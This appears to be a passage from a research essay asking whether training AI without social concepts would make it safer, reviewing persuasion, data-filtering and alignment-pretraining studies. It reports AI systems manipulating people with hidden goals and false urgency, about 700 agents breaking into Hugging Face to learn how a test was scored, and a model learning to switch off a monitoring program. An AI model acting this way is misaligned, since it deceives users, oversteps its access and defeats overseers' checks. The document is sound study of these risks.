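The role-swap stories would test whether the models trained on stories could tell a friend from someone who merely uses the word "friend". Researchers could also calculate the slowdown as Rathi and Radford did, but only on words that a reader could predict only by recognizing the friendship, such as the name of the person Ana trusts next. This would avoid the problem with the deadline stories, where ordinary words probably hid much of the effect.

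The model trained on code and measurements couldn't read the test stories, so its failure would mean little. Researchers would first have to teach it some English, perhaps from technical manuals, and then compare how quickly it learned friendship and an invented relation. If it learned friendship much faster, it would have already acquired much of what friendship requires from material with no people in it, and that would be strong evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

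Researchers should run the same test on the filtered story models, and a second test in which the prompt explains what a friend is. If the models learned friendship from a few dozen examples or a single paragraph, the filter would only have delayed the concept. Researchers could then widen the filter in stages, first to all close relationships, then to feelings, and finally to any mention of what someone believes or wants. At each stage they would record how quickly the model learned friendship and how much worse it did on unrelated subjects.

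## Whether a model without social concepts would be safer and still useful

Kumar and Garrabrant would expect a capable model with no concept of friendship, trust or embarrassment to be worse at manipulating people. Shah would expect it to be worse at doing what people want. Nobody has built such a model, but researchers have tested parts of both predictions.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

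If chatbots persuade people by understanding them, a chatbot that knows more about a person should be more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the statement with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

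The researchers tailored the conversations in several ways. The simplest was to put the person's opening opinion, and their reasons for it, in the model's prompt. They also trained the model on conversations labelled with people's age, gender, party and so on. Tailoring made less difference than other changes did. It moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point.

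| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The reward model was a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. The method is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared, a search for whatever will win people over. The reward model learned what persuades people from their reactions, so excluding psychology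 textbooks from the training data would not have prevented this.

Prompting the model to supply facts persuaded people more than prompting it to use psychological techniques. Two of the psychological prompts, which told the model to appeal to the listener's moral values or to draw out their experiences, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in people's views. But the claims were less accurate when the model made more of them. With the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under the prompt for facts, compared with 78 percent under other prompts.

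The number of claims also seems to explain why chatbots are now more persuasive than skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The chatbots moved opinions by 4.6 points more. When the researchers made a chatbot write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

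These conversations were between strangers, and friends may persuade each other differently. The effects also faded, with the chatbots' effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

Tailoring has worked better in some other studies. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes 2024 work by Matz and others in which messages matched to people's personality or politics were more persuasive than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was talking to. In the experiment reported in *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the chatbot depended more on the repeated conversations than on whether it had personal information about them.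 *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that people are more likely to follow an AI assistant than an expert even when the assistant's advice isn't tailored.

### Getting people to act

Psychological techniques may matter more when the aim is to get someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Supplying facts about the issue raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, the smallest effect of the eight strategies tested. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the techniques raised it by 23.7. Facts alone therefore achieved about two-thirds of the largest effect. Skladany's proposed ban on behavioural research might remove some of the remaining third,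 provided the model couldn't learn the techniques elsewhere.

Openly manipulative tactics have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in one version, told it to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In conversations about public policy, this instruction raised the share of replies containing such tactics from 8.8 to 30.3 percent but had no detectable extra effect on people's opinions or actions. In conversations about investments, however, it led more people to become surer of the choice the model favoured, and in those about food supplements, it led more people to switch to that choice.

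Outside paid conversations, a chatbot's main difficulty in persuading people is getting them onto the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant to use for several months. For eight weeks, some participants' assistants had secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Only 60 percent of the people with the secretly persuasive assistant had any conversation that mentioned basic income. Even if they accounted for the whole effect, their attitudes moved by less than 0.06 standard deviations on average, so passing remarks were also much less persuasive than an openly persuasive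 conversation.

### What this implies for removing psychology

The experiments varied the information the models were given, but not what they had learned about people from human text. They therefore don't test whether removing psychology from the training data would make a chatbot only slightly less persuasive, as the results taken together suggest. A model needs some knowledge of people to infer that waiting times matter to a voter thinking about health policy. The small effect of tailoring shows that facts about one person add little to a general understanding of people, but it doesn't show how persuasive a model without that understanding would be.

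The results also weaken the argument that reviewers can independently check a system that knows nothing about them. In the study with elite debaters, people could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A system designing a transit network could produce dozens of claims about capacity and cost without any model of its reviewers. If the reviewers couldn't check every claim, they might approve bad designs. Such a system would have no reason to choose misleading claims, but training it on reviewers' approval could still favour them.

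Reviewers are also more exposed than the people in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Most users seldom discuss basic income with a chatbot, but reviewers have to read the system's arguments as part of their job.

### When cleaner data makes a model harder to correct

Some developers remove toxic text, such as insults and slurs, from their training data, which is a small-scale version of keeping bad social behaviour out of a model. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text filtered for toxicity to different degrees. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. They also did worse on most kinds of general question, although this may be partly because they had less text to learn from. Removing the *least* toxic text instead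 produced the models that were best at recognising toxicity.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily developers could correct a model after its initial training, which Longpre and colleagues did not. Li's team trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They then tried to make each model less toxic by steering its activations or by training it to prefer better answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). The table gives toxicity scores on one test, where lower is better.

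| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and its predictions of ordinary text worsened much less. Adding more 4chan text stopped helping once it made up around 10 percent of the training data. The benefit also depended on the method of correction. Ordinary further training on good examples lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score by about 12 points and the clean model's by only 2, but the 4chan model had started higher, so the two ended up close together, at 37.6 and 39.3.

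Li and colleagues explain this in terms of how much features overlap. They define the *entanglement* of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature,

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. With *N* features in a smaller number *M* of dimensions, the most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

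The researchers trained a tiny transformer to represent 12 features in 4 dimensions, where this minimum overlap is 0.43. When they gave it few examples of some features, those features overlapped heavily with others. As they added examples, the overlap fell to about the same level as for the other features. If toxicity is rare in a model's training text, its direction may also lie close to the directions of harmless concepts, and steering the model away from toxicity would then damage those concepts too.

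The evidence for this explanation in the larger models is indirect. Probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained on the most 4chan text, but the researchers measured entanglement itself only in the tiny model. If the explanation is right, a filter that removed most stories about deceit could leave a model with a poor concept of deceit, mixed up with tact or secrecy. Developers would then find it harder to suppress deceit without harming those other concepts, much as the "loving" vector in Claude affected warmth and flattery together. A partial filter might therefore be worse than no filter. The experiments did not test a complete filter, since even the clean text contained a little toxicity.

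Rathi and Radford's most thoroughly filtered model learned to refuse medical questions more reliably, but it relied on the questions' unfamiliar words, and deceptive text would seldom contain any.

### Stories about AI

Developers can also change what a model reads about AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One read ordinary text. Another read text with most discussion of AI removed, along with stories about malevolent machines such as HAL 9000. The other two read ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in difficult situations.

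The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. One set of scenarios came from articles, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. A second set came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before it was trained as an assistant.

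| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, which gives some support to keeping harmful ideas out of a model. Adding good examples helped much more, and doing both was about as effective as adding the examples alone. In many of the added documents, an AI considers the harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and chooses the alternative. A model could hardly learn much from such a document without some concept of deception or trust.

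The differences persisted after all four models had the same further training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on text about bad AI systems now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on more examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later, which would fit the results on toxic text.

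The good examples lowered average scores on general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. They also didn't reliably protect the models from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task with real consequences.

Some developers may want to withhold only information about how models are overseen. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed accounts of how overseers monitor a model's reasoning could help it work out when they are watching, and Rathi and Radford mention filtering information about honeypots, which are traps that tempt a model to misbehave. Such filtering would hide some of the overseers' methods from the model but leave its concepts of people intact.

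### The characters a model can play

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation for why stories about AI affect an assistant's conduct. They argue that a language model first learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. For example, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without assistant training completed a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes a lukewarm one. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

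The theory predicts how training on one kind of answer will affect others. Suppose the training data contains answer *y* to prompt *x*. The probability that the Assistant is character *c* should then change roughly by Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

A model might initially assign a 95 percent probability to the Assistant being helpful and 5 percent to it being malicious. If a helpful Assistant would insert a security flaw without being asked 1 percent of the time, and a malicious one 50 percent of the time, then one example of such code raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious to 72 percent. If the user had asked for flawed code, and both kinds of Assistant would have supplied it equally often, the probability would stay at 5 percent.

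These numbers are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes also say they want to harm people, and this broader effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the first words of a sentence about its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Anthropic probably did not train it to want paperclips, but they are a familiar example of a dangerous AI's goal in writing about AI risk.

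A model without social concepts would have no honest or loyal characters to choose from. Developers could still train it on honest answers, but it might learn to give those answers without behaving honestly in new situations, because it would not distinguish an honest character from a dishonest one. It would also have no malicious characters to choose from, so training on insecure code should be less likely to make it hostile in general, which Garrabrant could count as a benefit.

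How much of a character remained would depend on the training text. A model trained on technical manuals and scientific papers would still learn the voice of a careful expert, and perhaps habits such as admitting uncertainty. A model trained only on code, proofs and measurements might have nothing resembling a character, and would behave more like a calculator. If developers then trained it by trial and error to pursue goals over long tasks, its behaviour would depend mostly on what they rewarded. Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant character accounts for all of a current model's behaviour or whether the model also has aims of its own outside that character. Any aims in a model without characters would be of this latter kind, which is poorly understood.

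### Science with and without human text

Several strong scientific systems have learned without text about people. AlphaFold learned from known protein sequences and structures. Google DeepMind's 2024 system AlphaGeometry learned from 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, close to the average for a gold medallist.

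Both systems are narrow, however. AlphaGeometry can add a point or a line to a diagram, but it can't read a paper in another field and notice that a method there might help. DeepMind built AlphaProof to prove theorems in many areas of mathematics, and used a language model to translate human-written problems into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

The most impressive AI results of 2026 came from models trained on human text. In November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the links with the lowest total weight that connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model. In December, GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

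These successes show that a developer who builds a science system without human text gives up the method that currently works best. Shah's expectation that learning to reason from people would be easier than discovering how to reason from scratch has held up well so far. The successes do not prove that mathematics requires social concepts, because most of the world's mathematics is in human writing and the companies had no reason to keep information about people out of the training data.

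Longpre and colleagues provide some evidence about which text a general model needs. They removed one kind of text at a time from a large collection and measured how well the resulting models answered questions. Removing books, about 7 percent of the collection, lowered the average score by 2.7 percent and the score on common-sense questions by 6.5 percent. Removing code and mathematics, about 19 percent, lowered the average by only 0.1 percent. But removing books made no difference on biomedical questions, which is encouraging for a specialised medical system of the kind MIRI describes. The models were small, however, and some of the differences were probably due to chance.

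Mathematics is a particularly good subject for a system without human models because nobody has to trust the system's account of its own work. A program can check a Lean proof, and persuasion can't make an invalid one pass. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is much less to review than a proof hundreds of pages long. Most engineering and medicine has no equivalent check. For example, a drug that looks good in a simulation still has to go through trials in patients.

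### Harms that don't depend on understanding people

Keeping social concepts out of a model would do little to reduce dangers that come from technical skill. The evaluation group METR found that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how a test was being scored. An attack like this can succeed by exploiting software flaws, without deceiving anyone. A system that understood programs and networks could still find those flaws even if it knew nothing about friendship or embarrassment.

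A model without social concepts could interfere with its overseers even if it didn't understand them. If a monitoring program slowed down its work, the model could learn by trial and error that it worked faster with the program switched off. Developers could try to prevent this by leaving out programming as well, as MIRI's medical proposal would, but a model that can't write programs would be much less useful for science.
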